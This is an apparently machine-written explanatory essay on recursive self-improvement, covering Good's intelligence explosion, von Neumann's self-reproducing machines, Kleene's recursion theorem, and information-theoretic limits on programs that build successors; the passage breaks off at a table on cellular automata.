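# Recursive self-improvement: can a program write a better successor, and does it need a teacher?

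## What is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system produces a more capable successor that is also better at producing successors. The system is usually a computer program that designs, writes or trains its replacement. If each successor does the same, the result is a chain of programs in which each owes its abilities partly to the one before. AI researchers have discussed such chains since the early years of the field, and they still disagree about how much of this has to happen for it to count as recursive self-improvement.

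The classic argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Getting from better machines to an explosion requires the further premise that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers later named this premise the proportionality thesis. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes the name in a dated list of terms that nearly thirty publications have used for these ideas.

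Good's machine starts out more intelligent than its makers. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, instead described a "seed AI" that starts out weak and that people design for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. At first the programmers do nearly all the work, while the AI improves small parts of itself against clear-cut measures that they supply. It takes on more of the work as it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky did not present this as a shortcut to AI, because a program that began with no intelligence would never get beyond tidying code.

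In an older proposal, from 1950, Alan Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then having a teacher educate it. He guessed that this education would take about as much work as a human child's. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes the passage alongside Good's. Good does not mention a teacher in his argument, and much of the disagreement between believers and sceptics is about whether a chain of improving programs can do without one.

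### Learning, self-modification and getting better at improving

A sorting program takes a list of numbers and returns them in ascending order, so 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. Some sorting programs need far fewer steps than others. Suppose a second program, W, writes sorting programs. A test suite, which a programmer prepared beforehand, runs each candidate on a thousand lists, compares the results with the correct answers and counts the steps. W keeps the candidate that sorts all thousand lists correctly in the fewest steps.

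After a week of searching, W may have found much faster sorting programs than it had on the first day. W itself is the same program as before, so this is not recursive self-improvement.

Suppose next that W records which kinds of candidate did well and proposes more of those kinds. Under Tom Mitchell's textbook definition, a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with experience. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from this definition. W now learns in this sense, as a spam filter does. But W's author wrote the rule that turns the record into new proposals, and that rule doesn't change however long W runs.

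A program can change its own code without improving. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves to escape detection and then do exactly what they did before. Even when the changes are useful, the gains can run out quickly. Yampolskiy considers a program that makes other programs faster and is applied to itself. The first pass might yield a 20% gain, the second 3%, and after a few more rounds nothing. These figures are only illustrative, but the gains shrink because the faster version looks for the same inefficiencies as the old one, and eventually it has removed all of them.

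The process is recursive only if W changes the part of itself that finds improvements, and finds better ones as a result. In Yampolskiy's phrase, such a system "gets better at getting better". The improver is whatever proposes and makes changes to the system, as distinct from what it works on. Yudkowsky illustrated this distinction with human culture. Knowledge accumulates, and each piece makes the next easier to acquire, but the brains that acquire it have stayed roughly constant. He called that a weakly self-improving process and reserved "strongly" for cases where the gains feed back into the improver.

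Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, put the same division into two equations, with robots in mind. Let *x* stand for what the robot has learned so far, *φ* for its improver (the procedures that choose its practice, score its attempts and update it), and *D* for its latest experience. In slightly simplified notation:

next *x* = U(*φ*, *x*, *D*)

next *φ* = R(*φ*, *x*, *D*)

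U updates the learner, and R revises the improver. The first line alone, with *φ* fixed, describes a robot that practises grasping and learns to drop fewer objects. If the robot also detects that its records contain too few cases of objects slipping, changes how it picks practice attempts, and trains by the new method from then on, *φ* has changed too. The loop closes when the new *φ* is used in the first line for the next round of learning.

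A revised improver may be worse than the old one, so Han and colleagues treat "the system revised its improver" and "the revised improver is better" as separate claims. For the second, they want a controlled comparison in which both improvers start from the same learner with the same resources, and independent tests measure how far each one gets. For W, this would mean giving the old and new versions the same sorting program and the same amount of computing, then seeing which produces the better result. A faster sorting program at the end of the week wouldn't show that the new W is better, because the old W might have found it too.

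### What a successor is made of

W is ordinary code, short enough for a person to read. Current AI systems are more unusual, and "writing a successor" to one can mean several things.

AI systems such as ChatGPT are built around a neural network, which passes data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights hold what the network has learned. Developers write training code rather than the weights themselves. The code runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train large models of this kind. They first collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of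 specialised chips. Post-training refines the model with further examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the training code rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer.

A model alone only turns inputs into outputs. Developers make it an agent, which can pursue a goal over many steps, by surrounding it with a scaffold of ordinary code, prompts, tools and memory. A better scaffold can let the agent do more without changing the model's weights.

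So a successor might be the old model in a new scaffold, a model that the old training code produced from better data, or a model produced by new training code. These options differ greatly in cost. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, regard scaffold changes as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because an agent can read and edit its own scaffold. New weights require a training run, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even testing an idea about training means paying for at least a small run.

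We can't tell whether a change is recursive just from which component it modifies. Pu and colleagues show this with three variants of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested work. The first adds a standing instruction to its own prompt to run the tests first, which changes how it works but not how it learns. The second edits a different prompt, the one that selects examples for its future training, so that more of them show corrections of this mistake. This changes how it learns. The third replaces the procedure that revises such selection rules. The old procedure adjusted a single rule by counting failures, while the new one searches over several candidate rules and stays in place for later rounds. Only the third variant meets their definition of recursive self-improvement, although the first two also make lasting changes to themselves.

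Other definitions are looser. Cunningham cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories compounds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for the maximalist version and says the company has not reached it, though its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the cycle can run through a research organisation made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, rather than a single program.

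Yampolskiy would not have counted all of this as self-improvement. He argued that human scientists who use better software tools to build better AI are not improving themselves, because the scientists stay the same. His objection has some merit, since a loose enough definition would include any industry that uses its own products to make better products. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a test that works for both a single program and a laboratory. A system passes if a change it keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. The test does not consider how large the effect is, so a series of improvements could pass even if each added less than the one before and progress eventually stopped.

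### Who decides what counts as better

Everything W achieved in its first week depended on the test suite. Without it, W would have had no way to rank its candidates. An evaluator is whatever determines whether one version is better than another. A driving examiner is an evaluator, and so is a bathroom scale for someone on a diet. Because "better" means nothing until something defines it, Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI, include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement.

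Some evaluators can be trusted more than others. A verifier is an evaluator whose positive result can be relied on for the property it checks. For example, a completed sudoku is correct if every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once and the printed clues are unchanged, no matter who produced it or how. W's test suite is not a verifier, because a candidate might sort all thousand lists and then fail on a longer one. A proof checker, a program that confirms each step of a mathematical proof, could act as a verifier here if W supplied a proof that its candidate sorts every possible list. A positive result would cover only what was proved, so the candidate could sort correctly and still be far too slow.

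Here, a teacher is a source outside the learner that answers its questions or corrects its output, rather than only passing or failing it, and that may be wrong. A piano teacher, for example, hears a wrong note and shows the pupil a better fingering, though the advice is sometimes bad. Similarly, an experienced programmer who read W's candidates and suggested a quicker method would be W's teacher.

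An oracle, by contrast, is an idealisation from the theory of computation. It is assumed to answer every question of a stated kind correctly, even where no program could. W could use one when a candidate keeps running and W cannot tell whether it is slow or will never finish. No program can answer that question correctly for all programs, but an oracle for it would. Although nobody can build such an oracle, theorists find it useful to work out what would follow if they had one.

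An external signal is information that a system receives from outside rather than computing from what it already holds. A weather forecaster gets one each morning by looking out of the window. The test suite's thousand correct answers are external signals for W, and a programmer's advice would be another. A system runs in a closed loop when it makes its own proposals, training data and judgements with no external signal, like a student who writes, sits and marks her own exam without any books. Chen and colleagues use "closed loop" more broadly, for any system that applies its own improvements without human review. A program that checked its ideas against laboratory measurements could count as closed in their sense, even though the measurements are external signals. The narrower sense is what matters for the question of where knowledge comes from.

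Without the test suite, nothing outside W checks its work. W can still write candidates, run them, count their steps and write its own tests. But if W's code defines sorting only as "the numbers in the output ascend", a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list will pass every test W writes, since an empty list has nothing out of order. Hardly any program takes fewer steps, so W will keep it. Running W for longer won't correct the mistake, because W's own tests count the program as a success.

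Suppose instead that W's code contains the full definition of sorting, which is that the output ascends and consists of exactly the numbers that went in. The tests W writes for itself then reject the empty list, and W may go on finding faster sorting programs for a long time without supervision. Both versions of W run in a closed loop, but their author gave them different definitions at the start.

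Sorting is an easy case because its full definition fits in one sentence. The example leaves several questions open for a chain of programs meant to become more capable in general. Can W write a better W, or does something get lost at each step, as John von Neumann thought would happen to machines below a certain level of complexity? What would W have to pass on: its code, its definition of sorting, its record of failures? Where could a later W get knowledge that no earlier W had and that its author never supplied? Who would judge a successor's work if neither its predecessor nor any person could check it?

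## Can a program build a program more capable than itself?

A car factory is far more complicated than a car, and a watchmaker is more complicated than a watch. If a maker always had to be more complex than what it makes, each program would write a successor simpler than itself, and recursive self-improvement would be impossible.

The mathematician John von Neumann took this objection seriously in the late 1940s. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* (Rocha, 2025) explains that he was struck by the contrast between factories, which make machines simpler than themselves, and living things, which reproduce and sometimes have more complex descendants. He wanted to know what organisms have that factories lack.

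A machine that builds a copy of itself also faces a puzzle, because it needs a plan of itself. If the plan is part of the machine, a complete plan must include a drawing of the plan, a drawing of that drawing, and so on forever, so no finite machine could hold it.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a large container among an unlimited supply of simple parts, which it can pick up and join together. It carries a tape with a coded description of some machine on it. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, describes its three units:

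- The constructor, A, reads a description and builds whatever machine it describes.
- The copier, B, duplicates any tape without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, makes the other two work in the right order.

Now suppose the tape describes A, B and C themselves. The controller first starts the copier, which copies the tape. It then starts the constructor, which follows the description to build a new A, B and C from loose parts. Finally, the controller attaches the copied tape to the new machine and releases the machine. The new machine has everything the old one had, so it can reproduce in the same way.

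The tape describes only the three units, not itself, so the endless series of drawings never starts. The new machine gets its tape from the copier, which doesn't need a description of the tape. The machine therefore uses the tape twice, once as instructions and once as text to copy. Living cells do the same with DNA, which they decode to make proteins and separately copy for their offspring. Rocha points out that von Neumann proposed this scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

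To let offspring differ from their parents, von Neumann added a fourth unit, D, which does some other job. If an accident changes the part of the tape that describes D, the parent keeps its old D, but its offspring and later generations will have the new one because they inherit the altered description. The new D may do something that the parent could not. The parent can build it without understanding it, since the constructor follows any description. Most accidents would be useless or harmful, and one that damages the description of A, B or C can leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

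Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can, if properly arranged, build more complex ones. He thought this process could become explosive. He did not say what the critical size is, and he had no exact definition of complexity. He meant roughly how difficult a machine's tasks are, which is different from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

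He completed one detailed design, on a grid of squares that each take one of 29 states. One machine with its tape needed about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995. The design leaves out energy and repair, and it doesn't explain how the first such machine could arise. The design still refutes the supposed law, because one machine that can build a more capable machine is a counterexample.

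### Programs that use their own description

The same trick works with text. Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the instruction itself:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

The words outside the quotation marks act as the machine, and the words inside are the tape. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) gives a one-line Python example and matches its parts to von Neumann's units.

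The logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem extends self-printing to any computation on a program's own text. Let *f* be any procedure that takes the text of a program and always produces the text of a program. The theorem states that some program *e* behaves exactly like *f*(*e*), giving the same output for every input. For example, if *f* turns any text into a program that prints that text, *e* prints its own text and is therefore a quine. If *f* turns any text into a program that reports the text's length, *e* reports its own length.

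The proof takes three steps:

1. For any program *u*, let *d*(*u*) be the program that runs *u* on *u*'s own text and then runs whatever program comes out.
2. Let *v* be the program that takes the text of any program *u* and outputs *f*(*d*(*u*)).
3. Let *e* be *d*(*v*). By step 1, *e* runs *v* on *v*'s own text and then runs the result. By step 2, that result is *f*(*d*(*v*)), which is *f*(*e*). So *e* behaves like *f*(*e*).

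For self-improvement, let *f* turn any text into a program that outputs an edited version of that text. Then *e* outputs an edited version of itself, so a program can work on its own code without paradox. The theorem also holds for editing methods that make every program worse, so whether the edit is an improvement depends entirely on the method in *f*.

Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that improves itself by simulating its own code for a limited number of steps, scoring the result, and editing the code based on the score. The simulation is limited because it might otherwise never finish. They call this self-simulation "introspection", meaning a kind of computation, not consciousness. They conjecture that it is the counterpart of von Neumann's critical size, so that systems without it cannot keep improving themselves on their own.

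They prove a narrower theorem, about a system that can work out and carry out any edit to any part of itself, and can still do so afterwards. One possible edit changes nothing. To carry it out, the system must output its entire code, so it must be able to recover a complete description of itself. A finite text can't contain a full copy of itself as a smaller part, so the system must store the description in a form that another part of it expands, much as von Neumann's constructor expands the tape. The theorem assumes that the system is finite, computes its own edits, and isn't given its own code.

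Few real systems meet these conditions, and it is unclear whether they need to. An ordinary program can read its own source code from a file with the operating system's help. The program still depends on outside support, as Zhang and colleagues would point out, but that support is reliable and easy to provide. A system can also improve a great deal without being able to change every part of itself.

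Their case against current language models has a similar weakness. They argue that no established evidence shows deployed models reading and controlling their own weights, which are also far too large to fit into the text a model can process at once. But human developers don't write weights. They improve the training code, and a model could do the same without reading its own weights. Also, even a system with a perfect copy of its own code might not be able to tell which edit would help.

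In the other direction, Zhang and colleagues prove that a program with the structure they describe can turn itself into any other program in a finite number of steps. It can even replace the part that does the replacing, by storing the new version of that part as inactive data, handing control to it, and then overwriting the old version.

In their proof, the system reaches a given program by going through all possible texts, shortest first, and accepting each one in turn. If a more capable program exists, its text will come up eventually. In this sense a program can easily build one more capable than itself, but the method is useless in practice. If each character can take 256 values, there are more than 10^240 possible texts of just 100 characters, and accepting them all does not identify which are improvements.

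The hard part is recognising a better successor, and no method can do that for every possible program. Current AI has a practical version of this problem. A researcher quoted by Der Spiegel (2026) said that humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. He warned that self-improvement may stop after one round if the AI can't tell whether its results are good.

### Better successors, endless chains and ceilings

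People who say that recursive self-improvement is possible may mean any of three things:

- Each successor is more capable than the program that made it.
- The chain of successors never stops.
- Capability has no ceiling, so the chain eventually passes any level we care to name.

Von Neumann's machine shows only that a successor can be more capable than its maker. Hall (2007) argues in *Self-improving AI* that if humans can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI could presumably build another at the same level, but that this doesn't mean either could improve without limit.

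Suppose a program scores 100 points on a test of capability. Its successor gains 10 points, the next gains 5, the next 2.5, and so on, with each gain half the one before. After *n* generations the total gain is 20 × (1 − 1/2^*n*), which is always less than 20. Every successor scores higher than the one before, but none reaches 120, even if the chain continues forever.

Shrinking gains don't always lead to a ceiling, though. If each generation gains 10 points divided by its generation number, the gains are 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on, and their total eventually passes any number. The table compares this total with that of a chain that gains 10 points every generation.

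| Gain in each generation | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each time | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 19.98 | just under 20 |
| 10 divided by the generation number | 10 | 15 | 18.3 | 29.3 | 74.9 |
| Always 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100 | 10,000 |

The top two rows are identical for two generations, although only one has a ceiling. A few rounds of results from a real system may therefore be a poor guide to its long-term progress. A chain without a ceiling can also improve too slowly to matter, as in the middle row, where gaining about 144 points takes a million generations.

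Even if self-improvement has a ceiling, that ceiling might be very high. Yudkowsky makes this point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He compares a limited intelligence explosion to a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but is hot enough to kill anyone nearby.

Compilers are a real counterpart to the program Yampolskiy imagines, which speeds up other programs and is applied to itself. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run, and an optimising compiler also makes those instructions faster. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used compilers that compile themselves as an analogy in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay. Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang concluded an intelligence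 explosion looks less plausible the more closely we examine its assumptions.

Suppose we write an optimising compiler in the language it compiles and run it on its own source code. The result is a faster compiler. If we then run the faster compiler on the same source code, it produces the same output as before in less time, so repeating the process brings no further improvement.

Believers in an intelligence explosion can accept all of this. Yudkowsky himself made the argument in *Recursion, Magic* (2008), where he also considered an exception. A compiler that runs out of time before it has tried every optimisation would find more of them if it ran faster. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, it can then do 20% more optimising in the same time, so the next version is 24% faster than the original. The one after that is 24.8% faster, and the total speedup levels off at 25%. Each extra gain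 is a fifth of the one before, so the total has a limit for the same reason as in the chain whose gains halve.

The compiler has to preserve what a program does and can change only how fast it runs. It never discovers a new method of optimising, whereas an AI that designs AI systems might discover new methods of design. The example shows that running a program on itself isn't enough to start an intelligence explosion, but we can't infer from it how quickly the gains would shrink for a system that can invent methods.

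Chiang also doubted that someone with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise another person's from 300 to 350. The blogger cowtrix replied in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* that going from 300 to 301 sounds much easier, and that fifty such steps would reach 350. A smaller first step is more believable, but this reply assumes that every later step is as large, which sceptics doubt. If each gain were half the one before, the IQ would never reach 302.

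### Why a chain might stall

The sceptics can also point to decades of failed attempts, in which learning programs repeatedly made progress for a while and then stopped improving. Hall reports that many AI researchers had come to regard the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as a mistake, which they called the "bootstrap fallacy".

The best-known attempt is Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which could change others, including the ones that made the changes. For example, it began with "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". Eurisko designed fleets for a war game called Traveller and became champion without having played a human before. But it eventually stopped making progress, even though it could modify how it improved itself and Lenat helped prune its heuristics.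 Yudkowsky argues that it stalled because it searched partly blindly and partly by simple rules, without the abstract understanding that lets people skip most possibilities.

Hall also argues more generally that any learner quick enough to be useful will eventually meet something that its assumptions prevent it from learning. Every learner needs some assumptions about what it is likely to find, known as its inductive bias. Strong assumptions make learning fast but limit what can be learned, while weak ones leave too many possibilities to search.

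Hall himself rejected the sceptical conclusion. He argued that evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, so by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions too, but a scientific community holds many different assumptions and over time replaces those that fail. He saw no upper limit to what science can learn, and he concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but that it would take a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would be slower than many people imagined.

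This is a reasonable answer to the claim that every learner must get stuck, although science may have a limit that it hasn't reached yet. Science is also a poor model for a closed loop, since experiments constantly give scientists external signals. One of Hall's reasons for expecting slow progress has not held up. He predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but programming is now one of the things AI does best.

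The AI researcher François Chollet made a different objection in a 2017 essay. He wrote that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than its own (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). Civilisation improves our ability to solve problems, through books, computers, mathematics and the work of countless people. Chollet expected future AI systems to contribute to that process as we do, but he thought no single system would be able to build something greater than itself. He added that when one part of a system improves quickly, other parts become bottlenecks. He thought this was why science had advanced at a roughly steady pace even though each generation of scientists had better tools.

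The strongest part of Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI addresses Chollet's point that none of the billions of human brains so far has designed an intelligence greater than its own. Those brains all share nearly the same design, so they amount to billions of tests of one design. Yudkowsky says that by Chollet's reasoning, we could observe that even the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets and conclude that no human will ever walk on the Moon. Software can vary much more than brains do in size and speed, and it can copy what it has learned instead of teaching each newcomer from scratch. An AI also doesn't have to work alone. A laboratory running thousands of copies of a model is more like a small civilisation than a single brain, so Chollet's point about individuals would not rule out a chain of such laboratories.

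The argument about bottlenecks is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks because people find ways around them. He broadly agrees that recent science has not sped up, but blames human bureaucracy. He also imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but still have to wait for their computer experiments. He suggests that progress might then be only 50 times faster, which would still be an enormous change.

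That figure is a guess, and it depends on how much of the work has to wait for experiments and training runs. If thinking becomes a thousand times faster but 2% of the work doesn't speed up at all, the whole process becomes about 48 times faster. If 10% of the work doesn't speed up, the whole process can't become more than ten times faster, however fast the thinking gets.

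## Where can a successor's new knowledge come from?

If experiments slow an improving system down, the obvious remedy is a closed loop, in which each program works out its successor by computation alone. Information theory strictly limits how much information such a chain can add. This limit seems to rule out the closed loop, but it applies to information in a technical sense, which is different from what most people mean by knowledge.

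### How much can a closed chain add?

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the object and then stops. A text of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has a low K because one line of code can print it. If we choose the digits by tossing a coin, the shortest program will almost certainly be about as long as the text. There are far fewer short programs than texts, so fewer than one text in a thousand can be shortened by even ten bits. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, and no program can calculate K for every object.

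Now suppose a program P1 runs without any input and outputs P2, which outputs P3, and so on. Anyone who has P1 can recreate the hundredth program by running P1, running whatever comes out, and stopping after 99 runs. A full recipe for the *n*th program therefore needs only the text of P1, the number *n*, and a fixed instruction for running the chain:

K(P*n*) ≤ K(P1) + K(*n*) + *c*

Here *c* is the length of the fixed instruction, which is the same for every *n*.

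Even a large number can be written in few bits. A billion takes about 30 binary digits, plus some extra bits to mark where the number ends. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) describes a code that needs at most log₂ *n* + 2 log₂ log₂ *n* + 1 bits in total for a number *n*, or about 41 bits for a billion. So apart from the constant, a billion generations can add at most about as much information as five letters of text.

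Peter de Blanc described a machine that builds a copy of itself with a model number one higher. Only finitely many machines are as simple as the first one or simpler, so at some point a machine in this series must build one more complex than itself. The claim that a machine can't output a more complex machine therefore isn't strictly true, although the billionth machine in this series differs from the first only in its model number.

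De Blanc was writing in a mailing-list discussion that Mahoney (2008) started with *Is there a model for RSI?*, which asked for a simulation of programs that become more intelligent without any outside information or tests. Later that year Mahoney drafted his own definition of recursive self-improvement, which Yampolskiy reports. In it, a goal is a function that scores a program's output. A program has that goal if extra running time never lowers its score and always raises it eventually. Roughly, one program improves on another if both have the same goal and it can score higher in the same time. An improving sequence is an endless series of programs in which each improves on the one before. The first program is recursively self-improving if every program in the series outputs the next.

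Mahoney proved that the complexity of the *n*th program grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. Yampolskiy took this to mean that self-improving programs could gain very little knowledge in practice. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) uses a similar bound as a test for open-ended systems. The complexity of such a system's history after *n* steps must eventually exceed 2 log₂ *n* bits (about 60 bits for a billion steps), because otherwise a fixed program with a step counter could reproduce it.

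### The statistical version

Kolmogorov complexity applies to single objects. The data-processing inequality is a similar limit for probabilities.

Suppose a friend tosses a coin and tells you the result over a bad phone line, so that you hear it correctly nine times out of ten. What you heard carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin, whereas a perfect line would give you 1 bit. You can write the message down, translate it or analyse it on a supercomputer, but you will never guess the coin correctly more than 90% of the time. In general, let W be the fact you care about, X your data, and Y anything you compute from X without further contact with W. Then:

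I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

I stands for mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about the other, on average.

For an AI system, W might be how a disease spreads, X the text the system learned from, and Y everything it and its successors write. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* applies the inequality to models that train on their own output. Such a model cannot gain information about its task without an external signal, but it can if verifiers or an environment provide one.

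In an example from the essay *ai cannibalism*, a person picks one output out of 1,024, which adds at most 10 bits of information. Five such choices could still add more information than a billion generations of a closed chain.

However, counting every verifier as a source of outside information is odd. A proof checker is an ordinary program, and a model's developers could include a copy of it in the system. The loop would then be closed, and the inequality would allow no gain, even though the checker would accept and reject the same proofs as before and so be just as useful. This suggests that the inequality leaves out something important about learning.

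### Does a better program have to be more complex?

These limits rule out self-improvement only if a better program must contain more information. The Twitter user @atroyn argued that self-improvement is impossible in a thread that *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes and disputes. He defined intelligence as the ability to predict the world correctly. He argued that a program that predicts more of the world must have a higher K, and that no program can output another with a higher K than its own. It would follow that no program can write a more intelligent successor.

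The assumption that a better predictor must contain more information is false. One commenter on the post imagined two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The second stores the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity, and calculates a curve. The second program predicts better even though it contains less information. A bad predictor can also have a very high K if it stores megabytes of false data.

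Another commenter suggested that @atroyn meant P1 to be the shortest program that predicts as well as it does. In that case, no better predictor could be shorter than P1. But a program that people write is very unlikely to be the shortest for its level of ability, so its successors could become much better without becoming more complex. The bound also limits only the information that the chain adds to P1, and if P1 is a large AI model, it already contains an enormous amount from its training data.

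Legg proved that a program that can learn to predict every sequence of 0s and 1s with complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*, even if it has unlimited time and data. For any predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor and always writing down the digit it did not predict. The predictor gets every digit wrong, yet the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because we can generate it with the predictor and one short instruction.

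This limit applies to a closed chain however long it runs. None of its first billion programs can learn every sequence whose complexity exceeds P1's by more than about 41 bits, give or take a constant. But learning *every* sequence is a very demanding standard. Legg points out that a trivial program that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that starts with a million random digits and continues with zeros forever. Simple programs can learn many complex sequences, as long as nobody designs the sequences to defeat them.

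Yudkowsky makes a more general objection in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008). He accepts that a closed system can't increase its Kolmogorov complexity but argues that this has little to do with its abilities. He imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a whole universe, in which life evolves and builds a civilisation across many galaxies. The civilisation has science, computers and trillions of years of experience, but its complexity is still only about 400 bits, because the short program generates all of it. One human brain has a much higher complexity, since it takes many bits to specify that particular brain, but the civilisation would be far better at mathematics. Conversely, adding random digits to a program raises its complexity without making it more capable.

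This thought experiment requires unlimited computing power, so we can't use it to predict how far a real program would get. It does show that a program with a low K can be very capable. Mahoney's own result supports this, since the programs in his sequence improve forever while their complexity hardly grows. In a message quoted in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), Mahoney also admitted that his definitions could not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from a simple one that would do better with more running time.

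McCabe (2008) gave a more practical example in his reply to de Blanc. A billion PCs together can do far more than one PC, but they have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, because "make a billion of these" is a short instruction.

Yudkowsky concedes that a closed program has limits. For example, it can't correctly tell which programs eventually stop and which run forever if they are more than slightly more complex than itself. But he doubts that observing the outside world would help much. Even if a light in the sky flashed the correct answers, the program would have no good reason to believe them unless it already trusted the light.

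### A hidden coin and a pair of primes

Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it with a hand. A program cannot compute which side is up, and neither can a more intelligent successor. To find out, either one has to look at the coin or get the answer from someone who has.

Suppose someone asks which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,633. We can work this out from the number alone. If we divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, we find on the 24th attempt that it equals 89 × 97. We now know something we didn't know before, although the number determined the answer all along.

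Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, a number's prime factors contain almost no information beyond the number itself, because a short program can calculate them from it. But that program may take a very long time. If the number were the product of two 300-digit primes, dividing it by every prime in turn would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Faster methods exist, but their running time also rises steeply as the numbers get longer.

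The classical measures leave out computing time because they assume an observer with unlimited time. They also imply that the total information is the same whatever order the data arrive in. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that order matters a great deal to a real predictor. A predictor that sees two primes first can easily calculate their product, but one that sees the product first may not have time to work out the primes, which will then look almost random. Finzi and colleagues prove that such gaps exist for predictors with limited time, assuming that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse. Most cryptography depends on this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

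### Measuring what a limited learner can learn

DeepMind's AlphaZero is a larger example of the same problem. It learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself, given only the rules. Finzi and colleagues note that the rules fit into a few hundred bytes and that the training method is also short, while the resulting network has tens of millions of weights. Anyone with the rules, the training program and its random starting numbers could recreate the network by running the training again, so by the classical measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

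Perfect chess contains even less information in this sense. Given enough time, a short program could find the best move in any position by checking every possible continuation. No real computer has enough time, so a player needs knowledge that the short program doesn't need, such as which openings work and how much a knight is worth.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes time into account, which they call epiplexity. Imagine sending a large set of data to a friend in two parts. First you send a program that predicts the data, and then you send the corrections your friend needs to recover the data exactly. The program has to run within a time limit T. You choose the program P that makes the whole message as short as possible, on average:

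message length = length of P + expected length of the corrections

The length of the best P is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that a learner with this time limit can find. The length of the corrections is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that learner.

Alternating digits have little entropy or epiplexity, because a tiny program predicts them perfectly. Coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, since the best program assigns equal chances to both results and leaves the corrections to specify each toss. A good random-number generator expands a short secret number into a long string of digits, so the string has low Kolmogorov complexity. But the string looks random to a learner that can't find the secret number in time.

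Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A network's errors never fall if the data have little structure, fall quickly and then level off if the data have only a simple pattern, and keep falling for a long time if there is a lot of structure to learn. The area between the error curve and its final level is therefore a rough estimate of epiplexity.

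They tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three cells, so eight bits are enough to specify a rule, and there are 256 rules in total. The researchers started with rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The results for three rules were very different:

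| Rule | Result after 48 steps | What happened in training | Remaining randomness | Structure learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
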